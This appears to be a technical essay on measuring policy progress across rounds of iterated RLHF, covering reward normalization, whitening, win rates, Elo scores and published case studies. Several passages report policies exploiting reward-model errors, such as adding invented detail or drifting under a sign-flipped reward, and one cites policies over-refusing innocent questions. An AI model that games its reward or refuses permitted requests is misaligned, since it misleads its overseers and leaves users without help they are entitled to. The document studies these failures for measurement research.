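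A single reference response can be unusually good or bad, so the score on any one prompt is noisy. A team comparing rounds should save the references and have every version of the reward model score the same ones. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses using "I don't know" as the reference instead. This text is the same in every round and doesn't need to be generated. But it is a better answer to an unanswerable question than to an easy one, so the same score difference from it means different things on different prompts.

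| Procedure | Removes an overall shift | Removes a different shift for each prompt | Removes a change of unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of the original model's scores | Yes | No | Yes, if the shift is the same for every prompt |
| Zero at human-written responses | Yes | No | No |
| Zero at held-out samples | Yes | No | No |
| Zero at a reference response to each prompt | Yes | Yes | No |

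The table applies to individual scores. For a policy's average score, the second and fourth procedures give the same result if the human-written responses answer exactly the prompts on which the team scores the policy. Subtracting the average score of those responses then changes the policy's average by the same amount as subtracting each response's score from the policy's score on the same prompt.

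Hou and colleagues also tried to control the scale of the reward model's scores during its training, because the scores were fluctuating widely. They added the sum of the two squared scores, r(x, chosen)² + r(x, rejected)², to the loss for each pair. This penalty pulls both scores towards zero and keeps the gap between them finite even when labels never conflict. With a penalty weight of 1, the gap in that case would settle at about 0.4. But the unit of the scores then depends on the weight, and their zero point can still drift when a new round adds better responses.

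### What standardization cancels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, prove that standardization removes any overall shift combined with any positive change of unit. They use the result in simulations, to compare trained reward models with a gold reward model. Suppose r2 = a × r1 + b, where a is a positive number and b is any constant. If r1 has mean μ and standard deviation σ on some set of responses, then r2 has mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ on the same set. Standardizing r2 gives

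(a × r1 + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (r1 − μ) / σ,

which is the standardized r1. The proof needs both means and both standard deviations to come from the same prompts and responses. If a team standardized version 1 on the round-1 policy's responses and version 2 on the round-2 policy's, nothing would cancel.

The proof also requires *a* to be positive. During the 2019 experiments, a code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy still produced fluent text, but it learned to make everything sexually explicit, because labellers had been told to rate such text very low. A reward model with its sign flipped can still have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's responses, so checking those two numbers would not reveal the error.

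Standardization doesn't fully remove a shift that differs by prompt, because b in the proof is a single constant. With r2 = a × r1 + c(x), subtracting the mean removes only the average of c(x), and the remaining variation also changes the standard deviation. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for poems, and version 1 scores the original model's responses to each kind at −1 and 1 equally often. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Version 2 adds 3 to version 1's scores for code and subtracts 3 from its scores for poems, so the original model's responses score 2 and 4 on code and −4 and −2 on poems. The mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 3.16. A new policy whose responses are all 1 point better gets a normalized score of 1.0 under version 1 and 0.32 under version 2, even though the two versions predict the same choice probabilities for every pair of responses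 to the same prompt.

Combining two of the methods above solves this. Let m(x) be the average score of several saved reference responses to prompt x, and let s be the standard deviation of those responses around their own prompt's average. Then

[r(x, y) − m(x)] / s

cancels both c(x) and a. In the code-and-poems example, s is 1 under both versions, and the new policy gets 1.0 from each.

Average reward scores can differ a lot between kinds of prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model after pretraining, applies one public reward model to several preference datasets. In data from Chatbot Arena, both the chosen and the rejected responses get high positive scores on average. In HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic released, both average below zero, though the chosen ones still score higher. Some of the gap between datasets may reflect real differences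 in quality, since the responses differ a lot in length. The paper warns that the scores have no common zero point across datasets and compares them only within each one.

### Agreement on the anchor set, disagreement elsewhere

Two reward-model versions that agree perfectly on saved responses may still score new ones on different scales. An anchor set is a fixed set of prompts and responses that every version scores to align their scales. Suppose its responses contain no invented facts, and their scores depend only on how clearly they are written. Both versions give these responses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and agree on every response.

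Suppose the round-1 policy has learned to add impressive but invented detail. Version 1 of the reward model, whose training data contained hardly any such responses, adds a point for each unit of invention. Labellers in round 2 mark these responses down, so version 2 subtracts a point per unit. The round-1 policy's responses have 1 point of clarity and 2 units of invention, and the round-2 policy's responses have 2 points of clarity and half a unit of invention.

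| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor set, average | 0 | 0 |
| Round-1 policy | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Round-2 policy | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The same-round score falls from 3.0 to 1.5, although the newer policy is clearer and invents less detail. Normalization changes none of these figures, because the two reward model versions already have the same mean and standard deviation on the anchor set. The versions rank the policies differently, and changing the zero or unit of their scales would not change either ranking. Adding some responses with invented detail to the anchor set would at least reveal this difference, but the team would then have to score those responses with every earlier version too.

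Two versions can also score the policies the same way but the anchor set differently. Suppose round-2 labellers are stricter about human-written summaries, and version 2 scores those summaries 1 point lower relative to everything else. If the human summaries define zero, every policy's score rises by 1 point, even if the policy hasn't changed. The 2019 experiments were partly protected against this because labellers kept comparing the original model's responses with the current policy's until the end of the run.

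### Normalizing on the current policy's own responses

All these methods depend on responses that stay the same. Many training runs instead standardize rewards on whatever the policy has just produced, which is called whitening. Meta did this in the PPO stage of Llama 2, to make training more stable and to keep the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. For a batch of responses with scores r_i, mean m and standard deviation s, the whitened scores are

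z_i = (r_i − m) / s.

Whitened rewards always average (m − m) / s = 0, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores. If three responses score −1, 0 and 1 early in training, their whitened rewards are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 9, 10 and 11 later in training give the same whitened rewards. The policy's average raw score has risen by 10 points under the same reward model, but its average whitened reward is still 0.

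The shifting zero point does little harm to training, but the unit of reward also changes. If the policy's responses become more alike and the standard deviation of their rewards drops from 2 to 0.5, a raw gap of 1 becomes 2 after whitening, where before it became 0.5. A fixed KL penalty is then a quarter as large relative to that gap.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards within that group. This also removes c(x), but it makes the average reward 0 on every prompt. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* describes such methods as anchoring the reward scale to the data distribution. In RLHF the current policy produces that data, so the anchor shifts whenever the policy changes.

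Rescaling by the best and worst results has a similar effect. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares training runs that used different kinds of reward, from a plain right-or-wrong mark to a model that scores each step of reasoning. Within each kind of reward and each level of compute, it calculates

(R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R).

This rescaling preserves the order of runs within a group, but the best run in every group scores 1, however good it is. The paper therefore also reports accuracy, where available, as a measure that all the runs share. If a team rescaled each round's checkpoints in this way, the best checkpoints of rounds 2 and 5 would both score 1.

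Researchers can whiten rewards during training and still track progress if they measure it separately. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) whitens the reward in every batch to train policies fairly against reward models with different scales. To measure each policy's improvement, it samples ten responses to each prompt and averages their scores under a separate, fixed reward model, over three training runs. In another experiment, it uses win rates against the initial policy, judged by a GPT model.

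A team can also use both kinds of normalization in one run. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* first rescales each reward with the constants from the initial policy and tracks the average reward on this scale. It then subtracts the average reward of the four responses to each prompt to get the signal that trains the policy.

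## Summarization and InstructGPT: win rates against a fixed reference

After the 2019 experiments, OpenAI's researchers continued to measure their policies by human comparison. Stiennon and colleagues reported how often labellers preferred a policy's summary to a human-written one. Ouyang and colleagues reported how often labellers preferred InstructGPT's response to a 175-billion-parameter supervised model's. Both are win rates against a fixed reference, meaning a policy or set of responses that never changes.

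For the policy of round k and a set of n prompts, the win rate is

W_k = (number of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's response to the reference response) / n.

This formula doesn't use reward-model scores. A new reward model with a different zero point or unit can change the win rate only by changing what the policy writes. In the running example, the logged reward fell from 1.2 to 0.4, but the win rate against the fine-tuned model might have risen from 70% for the round-1 policy to 85% for the round-2 policy.

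The prompts, the judge, the treatment of ties and the way the team samples from the policy must stay the same between rounds. In their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes randomness from generation, because this gave better summaries. A team that sampled with randomness in round 1 and without it in round 2 could see an improvement for that reason alone.

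### Summaries against human-written references

The reference summaries came from the TL;DR dataset, in which Reddit users summarize their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models on a set of comparisons that grew from roughly 11,000 to 42,000, 47,000 and then 65,000. The first generation had 1.3 billion parameters, the second had 6.7 billion, and the last two included models of both sizes. The reference summaries stayed the same throughout.

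Labellers preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times larger managed 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 70% of the time, but part of this came from writing longer summaries. To correct for length, the team fitted a Bradley-Terry model with one extra term:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ log(length of A / length of B).

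Here s_A and s_B are the two policies' scores, and γ measures how much labellers favour length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term. The larger policy's win rate then fell to about 65%.

The team used the same win rate to compare reward models from different generations. They drew many summaries from a supervised model, kept the one that a given reward model scored highest, and had labellers compare it with the reference. They did this with the final reward models, an earlier version trained on about 75% as much data, and ROUGE. As they drew more candidates, the win rate peaked sooner and at a much lower level for summaries chosen by ROUGE than for those chosen by any reward model.

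A win rate still depends on the people judging. Stiennon and colleagues worried that labellers' criteria would shift as new people joined and experienced ones did more of the task, so in most batches they included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the references. Neither set of summaries changed with the policy, so a shift in the supervised model's win rate would suggest that the labellers' criteria had changed. The rate stayed constant apart from noise.

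This check is better at catching changes in labellers' taste than carelessness. If labellers began to answer one comparison in five at random, a policy's win rate of 95% would fall to 86%, but a control comparison's win rate of 43% would move only to 44%. The team also measured how often labellers agreed with the researchers, which is a separate check on carelessness. In the main evaluation, they agreed 73% of the time. The paper reports no evaluation by labellers who had produced no training data.

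Human-written references are sometimes poor. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, labellers gave the references an average of 5.54 out of 7, and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. A policy could therefore beat these references often without being a good summarizer.

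### InstructGPT against a supervised model

InstructGPT's data also changed during the project. An early version, trained only on demonstrations, went into public testing in 2021, and its users became the main source of prompts for later training. But Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model for all the PPO policies in the paper, so their published win rates compare model sizes and training methods rather than successive rounds.

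The InstructGPT team chose the 175-billion-parameter supervised model as the reference because it performed near the middle of the models they wanted to compare. InstructGPT beat it 73.4% of the time. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, and those versions beat the reference 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, respectively. Each of these figures has a margin of about 2 points. In a direct comparison, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

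A policy trained on one group's preferences might please only that group. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group of labellers, who produced no training data and took no screening test. These labellers ranked the models in much the same way as the training labellers did. The team also split the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. The drop is small, but the second group of labellers came from the same vendors as the first, so these results are weak evidence about other users.

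The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. These customers had written for an instruction-following model, so their prompts probably put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar.

Labellers also had instructions to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The evaluation therefore tested what the team cared about most, not just how well the policy met the training criterion. But a team that changed its evaluation instructions between rounds could not compare its win rates across those rounds.

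### What a percentage point is worth

Win rates can't rise above 100%, so equal improvements in quality produce smaller and smaller increases. Log-odds, log[W / (1 − W)], don't have this ceiling. The standard error of the log-odds, for n independent comparisons without ties, is approximately

1 / √(n × W × (1 − W)).

| Win rate | Log-odds | Reference's wins in 500 comparisons | Standard error of log-odds |
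|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 250 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 150 | 0.10 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 75 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 25 | 0.21 |
| 97% | 3.48 | 15 | 0.26 |

Going from a 95% win rate to 97% raises the log-odds by 0.53, as much as going from 50% to 63%. With 500 comparisons in each round, the increase from 50% to 63% is about four standard errors, so the team can be confident that it's real. The increase from 95% to 97% is only 1.6 standard errors and comes from the reference winning 15 comparisons instead of 25. The team would need about 2,600 comparisons to measure the log-odds of a 95% win rate as precisely as 500 comparisons measure the log-odds of a 50% one.

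A weak reference therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves, which is a good reason to choose one near the middle of the range of policies being compared, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Their main win rates were between about 27% and 73%, where each comparison is most informative.

### From two win rates to a head-to-head result

Suppose the round-1 policy beats the reference 85% of the time and the round-2 policy beats it 95% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the difference in their log-odds is 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, so the round-2 policy should win 77% of direct comparisons with the round-1 policy. With 500 comparisons behind each win rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 84%. Comparing the two policies directly 500 times would narrow the interval to between 73% and 81% and would require half as many labels.

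This calculation can be checked against InstructGPT's results. Its win rate of 73.4% and FLAN's 29.8% imply that InstructGPT should beat FLAN 87% of the time, and the same calculation gives 88% for T0. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the models directly, InstructGPT beat FLAN 78 ± 4% of the time and T0 79 ± 4% of the time. Sampling error is too small to explain the gaps, although differences between evaluation runs might explain part of them.

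Differences between prompts can produce a gap of this size even if the Bradley-Terry model holds on every prompt. Suppose two policies and the reference are equally good on half the prompts. On the other half, the better policy scores 3 points above the reference and the worse one scores 3 points below it. Their overall win rates against the reference are 73% and 27%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those rates imply that the better policy beats the worse one 88% of the time. It actually wins half the comparisons on the first group of prompts and nearly all on the second, or 75% overall.

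When preferences are intransitive, the policy with the higher win rate against the reference can lose to the other policy in a direct comparison. Suppose the reference gives short answers that are often wrong, the round-1 policy gives plain, correct answers, and the round-2 policy gives polished answers with occasional invented details. Against the reference, the round-2 policy wins 95% of the time and the round-1 policy 85%. When judges see the two policies' answers together, they may notice a detail that appears in only one, check it, and prefer the round-1 answer 55% of the time. As with the cycles in Xing's Chatbot Arena data, no single score per policy fits all three results.

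### Permanent, chained and replaced references

A team can keep one reference for the whole project, compare each policy with the previous round's policy, or replace the reference when it becomes too weak. Suppose a project has ten rounds, and each new policy would beat the previous one 60% of the time. That is a gain of 0.41 in log-odds per round, or 4.05 in total. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the final policy would beat the original model 98% of the time. The table assumes 500 comparisons per round.

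| Design | Standard error of the last round's gain (0.41) | Standard error of the total gain (4.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model as permanent reference | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Chain, with each policy against the previous one | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Round-5 policy replaces the original model as reference | 0.18 | 0.20 |

With a fixed reference, the error in the last round's gain is larger than the gain itself. But the design compares every policy with the same reference, and a mistake in one round's evaluation doesn't affect the next round's.

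Because the two policies in each comparison are close in quality, the chain measures each step precisely. But the total is a sum of ten estimates, so their errors accumulate. Small biases are a bigger danger than random error. Suppose judges slightly favour whatever is new, and choose the newer of two equally good policies 52% of the time. After ten rounds without any improvement, the chain would imply that the last policy beats the original 69% of the time. With a permanent reference, the same bias would keep the win rate at 52% in every round, so the team would see no progress. If preferences are circular, a chain can also show a gain at every step even though the original model beats the final policy.

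The team can combine the two approaches by making the round-5 policy the new reference halfway through. It has already compared that policy with the original model, and this comparison links the earlier scores to the later ones. To find the total gain, the team adds the round-5 policy's log-odds against the original model to the final policy's log-odds against the round-5 policy. An error in the link shifts all the later totals equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons among rounds 6 to 10. The team can make the link more precise with extra comparisons between the two references.

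The policies from rounds 6 and 7 should also be compared with both the old and new references. These bridging comparisons test whether log-odds can be added across references. If a policy wins 77% of the time against the new reference, and the new reference wins 85% against the old one, the policy should win about 95% against the old one. A clearly different result would mean that scores against the old reference and scores against the new one aren't on the same scale.

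### A supervised model as reference through five rounds

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports win rates for the policy from each of several rounds against the same supervised model. The policies were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models trained on dialogue and on Reddit summaries.

Their reward model changed each round without new human labels. The team sampled several responses to each prompt from the current policy and calculated a quantity J, which grows as the reward model's scores for them spread apart. Each training step first moved the reward model's parameters θ to a temporary position,

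θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ),

and then used the ordinary preference loss L on the original labels, evaluated at that position, to update the original parameters:

θ_new = θ − α∇L(θ′).

The numbers η and α set the sizes of the two steps. The aim was to learn most from the old labels that also help to tell the new policy's responses apart. The adapted reward model did spread its scores for responses to the same prompt more widely than an ordinary one. The scale of its scores may therefore have changed along with its judgment, and the paper warns against comparing absolute scores from different reward models.

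Human judges and GPT-4 each compared the policies with the supervised model. The human judges didn't know which model had written which response. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Task and round | Human judges | GPT-4 | Human win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, round 1 | 48 / 32 / 20 | 44 / 44 / 12 | 71% |
| Harmlessness, round 2 | 63 / 28 / 9 | 65 / 31 / 4 | 88% |
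| Harmlessness, round 3 | 72 / 22 / 6 | 69 / 28 / 3 | 92% |
| Harmlessness, round 4 | 68 / 27 / 5 | 64 / 31 / 5 | 93% |
| Helpfulness, round 1 | 44 / 39 / 17 | 39 / 52 / 9 | 72% |
| Helpfulness, round 2 | 65 / 27 / 8 | 62 / 33 / 5 | 89% |
| Helpfulness, round 3 | 69 / 29 / 2 | 73 / 23 / 4 | 97% |
| Helpfulness, round 4 | 65 / 23 / 12 | 67 / 27 / 6 | 84% |
| Summaries, round 1 | 54 / 16 / 30 | 51 / 11 / 38 | 64% |
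| Summaries, round 2 | 57 / 12 / 31 | 55 / 15 / 30 | 65% |
| Summaries, round 3 | 63 / 15 / 22 | 67 / 14 / 19 | 74% |
| Summaries, round 4 | 77 / 7 / 16 | 78 / 5 / 17 | 83% |
| Summaries, round 5 | 69 / 12 / 19 | 72 / 8 / 20 | 78% |

The win rate rose until the second-to-last round and then fell by 4 to 8 points, on every task and with both judges. On the dialogue data, the reward kept rising during round 4. Wang and colleagues concluded that their method has an upper limit and that the reward may become unreliable in later rounds.

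The evidence for a decline is weaker than the consistent pattern suggests. The dialogue evaluations used 100 prompts each for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the difference in win share between two rounds has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The two judges also evaluated the same policies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experiments would be. The clearest change is in the human evaluation of helpfulness, where losses to the supervised model rose from 2 to 12 out of 100. That is nearly three standard errors, but it is the most striking of several changes one could pick out.

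Whether harmlessness declined in round 4 depends on how ties are counted. Human judges gave the policy fewer wins than in round 3, 68 instead of 72, but also fewer losses. The win rate falls from 83% to 81.5% if each tie counts as half a win, but rises from 92% to 93% if ties are left out. Leaving them out also discards information about how often the two models are equally good, and makes the result depend on very few losses.

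Ties affect comparisons between judges too. In round 1 of the harmlessness evaluation, GPT-4 gave the policy fewer wins than people did, 44% against 48%. But GPT-4 also called more ties, and with ties excluded, its win rate was 79% against the human judges' 71%. If a team replaces its judge between rounds, the win rate could rise or fall because the new judge calls ties more or less often. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately, as Wang and colleagues did, lets readers count ties the same way in every round.

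An AI judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions. For dialogue, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response was more helpful and harmless. For summaries, their printed instructions told it to assess potential harm and didn't mention accuracy or coverage. GPT-4's results on summaries were still close to the human ones, and across the annotations it agreed with people 91% of the time. But a policy that learned to leave out important facts might lose when people judge it and not when an AI judge follows those instructions literally.

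The choice of reference matters just as much. After the last round, the team compared the best policy for each task with one trained with ordinary PPO. The round-4 summarization policy, which had won 77% of human comparisons with the supervised model, won 54% against the PPO policy, tied 19% and lost 27%.

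## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: weekly retraining checked by human comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic retrained about once a week for five weeks. Each update included a new reward model, so the team measured progress by having crowdworkers compare the policies. The team then converted the results to the same scale as the reward model's predictions and found that the reward model had significantly overestimated the policy's improvement.

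### The weekly cycle

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the assistant. At each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

The first comparisons used responses from a 52-billion-parameter model without RLHF. The team had used context distillation to train it to respond as if a set of example conversations preceded every request. The second batch used rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several responses, usually 16, and the interface showed the one that an early reward model scored highest. RLHF policies wrote the responses for the last batch, called the "online" data.

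| Data | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

In each iteration, the team deployed its best policies, collected comparisons, and mixed them with the earlier data. It then trained new reward models and policies without starting from the previous iteration's versions. The policies always started from a context-distilled model, which can serve as a fixed reference, and the KL divergence measures drift from the same kind of starting point each time.

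The team also kept several policies in the interface at once, from different iterations and stages of training. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and mixing policies kept the data more varied. It also let crowdworkers choose directly between older and newer policies, so the same votes could measure progress and help train the next reward model.

### Why accuracy fell on newer data

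The figures of 74%, 70% and 67% are one reward model's accuracies on three test sets, so they don't show that the reward model got worse from week to week. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the responses having improved and become harder to tell apart. They also found that when they tested reward models only on pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

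A perfectly calibrated reward model would show this decline too, because its predictions disagree with the labels more often on pairs with closer scores. If every pair in a test set had the same score gap d, the model's expected accuracy would be σ(d), and accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67% would correspond to gaps of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71.

Noisier labels or a shortage of good responses in the training data could also lower the accuracy. More data of the same kind would raise it only slowly. According to a formula the team fitted to its helpfulness results, doubling the number of comparisons adds about 1 percentage point.

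A team could check whether retraining helped by testing the old and new reward models on the same recent comparisons, but the results would be an imperfect guide to the policies the models produce. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that accuracy predicted which reward model would train the better policy less reliably when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. On RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models, accuracy was negatively correlated with policy performance.

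### From win counts to Elo scores

The Elo scale comes from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose policy A beats policy B in N_A comparisons and loses N_B. Bai and colleagues give each policy a score r and choose the scores that maximize

−N_A log(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)) − N_B log(1 + e^(r_A − r_B)).

This is the reward model's training loss with the sign reversed, applied to whole policies instead of single responses. It is largest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals A's share of the wins. If A wins 64 comparisons out of 100, A's score is higher than B's by log(64/36), or 0.58.

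To convert this to Elo points, write the odds of winning in both notations:

10^(Elo difference / 400) = e^(score difference).

Taking logarithms gives an Elo difference of 400 / ln 10, or about 174, times the score difference. A 64% win rate therefore corresponds to 100 Elo points, the rule of thumb in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic's earlier paper using this method. A score difference of 1 corresponds to 174 points and a predicted win rate of 73%.

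With more than two policies, the team sums the expression over all pairs and fits the scores together. Only differences between scores matter, so one policy's score has to be set to zero. Bai and colleagues plotted their online policies relative to the context-distilled model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that ratings from separate fits can't simply be subtracted. If a team fits a new table every week, a rating of 300 one week and 350 the next may not mean a gain of 50, even with the same policy at zero, because the other policies or the judge may have changed.

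The treatment of ties also affects the scale. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker was unsure, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows the common leaderboard practice of counting a tie as half a win for each side. With 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties, the first method gives a lead of 159 points and the second gives 108.

Comparisons between policies don't always fit a single Elo scale. Anthropic hired professional writers to produce ideal assistant responses and had crowdworkers compare them with responses from two policies. The policy trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness beat the writers 56% of the time, and the policy trained only for helpfulness beat them 51% of the time. Those win rates put the first policy 35 Elo points ahead of the second, but crowdworkers preferred the second in the ordinary helpfulness comparisons. Bai and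 colleagues suspect that the writers' prompts differed from the crowdworkers' usual conversations, and they drew the writers' Elo score as a wide band.

Chess programs show how large such discrepancies can get. In *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, the strongest player is rated 3009 based on its games against one version of the Stockfish engine, but 2674 when the researchers fit all the games together. The 3009 rating implies a score of about 99.7% against that opponent. At that level, one more loss in a thousand games would lower the rating by about 50 points, so some of the difference may be chance. But the paper finds results that no single rating per player can reproduce.

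Elo scores can come from human judgments or from a reward model. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), another Anthropic paper, reports both kinds, some based on crowdworkers' choices and others calculated by multiplying a reward model's output by 400 / ln 10. Multiplying by a constant changes the unit but doesn't remove the reward model's errors.

### Four measurements of the same policies

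Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from the training runs of their final policies. The crowdworkers preferred the later snapshots to the starting model, but by less than the reward predicted. To locate the error, the team calculated Elo scores in four ways.

| Measurement | Conversations | Judge | How the Elo score is calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Reward model | Average reward × 174 |
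| Average reward on crowdworker data | Crowdworkers' test conversations | Reward model | Average reward × 174 |
| Reward model's choices | Crowdworkers' test conversations | Reward model | Fitted to win counts |
| Crowdworkers' choices | Crowdworkers' test conversations | People | Fitted to win counts |

Moving from held-out prompts to the crowdworkers' conversations isolates the effect of the conversations. On a held-out prompt, the policy adds one response to a conversation that other models wrote, while in a crowdworker test, the two policies being compared write all the assistant's turns. This change explained a significant part of the overestimate. Ackermann and colleagues correct for a different problem, in which the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data. Here, the earlier turns also changed.

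A reward model might pick the right response but score it too far above the other. Non-transitivity can have a similar effect. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 above C, then A scores 4 above C, which implies a 98% win rate, but Bai and colleagues would expect the real lead to be smaller. To test whether exaggerated scores were to blame, the team counted each score gap as a win or loss instead of using average scores, then refit the Elo scores. This made little difference, so they concluded that exaggerated scores weren't the main problem.

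What remains is the difference between the reward model's choices and people's choices on the same responses. Bai and colleagues treat this as a failure of the reward model to rank responses as people do. But part of the difference could arise even with a perfect reward model, because the reward model always picks the higher score and people don't. Suppose the new policy's response scores 2 points higher in 70% of comparisons and 2 points lower in the other 30%, and people choose exactly as often as these gaps predict. The three ways of calculating the new policy's lead then give different answers:

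- the average reward gap of 0.8 gives 139 points;
- the reward model's choices, a 70% win rate, give 147 points;
- people's choices, a 65% win rate, give 109 points.

The first two figures nearly agree and both are well above the third, even though the reward model has no error. A team could correct for this by averaging the reward model's predicted probabilities and fitting Elo scores to the averages. In the example, this also gives 109. Any remaining difference would be a real disagreement between the reward model and people.

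The predictions had looked reliable on ordinary test data, which contained the kinds of responses the reward models had learned from. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on the mixture with red-teaming data were slightly underconfident. Calibration can persist when the policy changes. On the answer-key tasks in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the average calibration error on the changing model's answers was 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge.

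*CHARM* (2025) proposes a correction for reward models that overrate a particular policy. It uses that policy's Elo score from human votes to calculate how often the policy should beat a reference. It then adds a constant to the policy's rewards so that the reward model's win rate matches, and uses the corrected choices as new training data. The method needs human votes on the overrated policy first, so in iterated RLHF a team would have to collect them for every new policy. A single constant also can't show which of the policy's responses the reward model overrates.

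All four measurements concern policies trained against a known reward model, so a change of reward model version doesn't explain the problem. The size of an increase in reward can be misleading even within a round. Comparing scores from different rounds, each given by that round's own reward model, adds a further problem because the zero point and unit of the scores also change.

### Equal-sized datasets

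Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online policy to earlier RLHF policies, but its training used about 20% more data and improved settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies trained only for helpfulness. One used a reward model trained on 44,000 base comparisons. The other used a reward model trained on about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

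The team concluded that online training works and that its benefits don't come only from extra data or better settings. The result rules out those two explanations, but it doesn't show how much the online data contributed. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which alone might have produced much of the gain. The two runs also differed in their training prompts, because each drew some of them from its own comparison data. A third run on an equal mixture of base and rejection-sampling data would have shown what the online comparisons added.

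The judges may also have favoured the mixture for reasons unrelated to quality. The base data was the oldest, so if workers' standards changed during the project, a reward model trained partly on recent labels would match the current judges better.

### Training against one half, testing with the other

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to detect overoptimization. They split the base and rejection-sampling data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score it. They subtracted each reward model's average score on a held-out set to align the zero points, and plotted both scores throughout training.

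In the main experiment, the two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model's score rose above the other score. The likelier explanation is that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the reward model it was training against, since a simple difference in units would have separated the curves from the start. The 150,000 figure is not a general threshold, because responses in these experiments were at most 32 tokens (word pieces) long, compared with 128 in the team's other runs.

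The team repeated the test with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. Small policies trained against equally small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

The test misses errors that both reward models share. Both halves came from the same workers, under the same instructions, so a bias in the labels would raise both scores. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found the kind of error that a split-half test could easily miss. It trained policies on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and rescored them with different reward models. When harmlessness had a high weight, the policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model rewarded these refusals, but the held-out one penalized them.

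Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the reward gain took about four times the KL divergence. They explain that a small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to the change's size, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. The slope of reward against the square root of KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare rounds, because it depends on the reward model's units. If a new reward model doubled every score gap, the slope would double even if the policy were the same.

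### Changes in the people who judge

The pool of workers who compared responses for Anthropic also changed during the project. The team began with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, identified about 20 who had produced some 80% of the data, and kept the best of them. It also hired people through Upwork, a freelance platform. Bai and colleagues say that the workers' quality probably improved over the project, and that these changes make the online training harder to judge. The team was in daily contact with its regular workers, discussed difficult cases with them, and partway through sent them ideas for more advanced conversations. During the online phase it also let the Upwork workers edit responses, which affected less than 10% of the online data.

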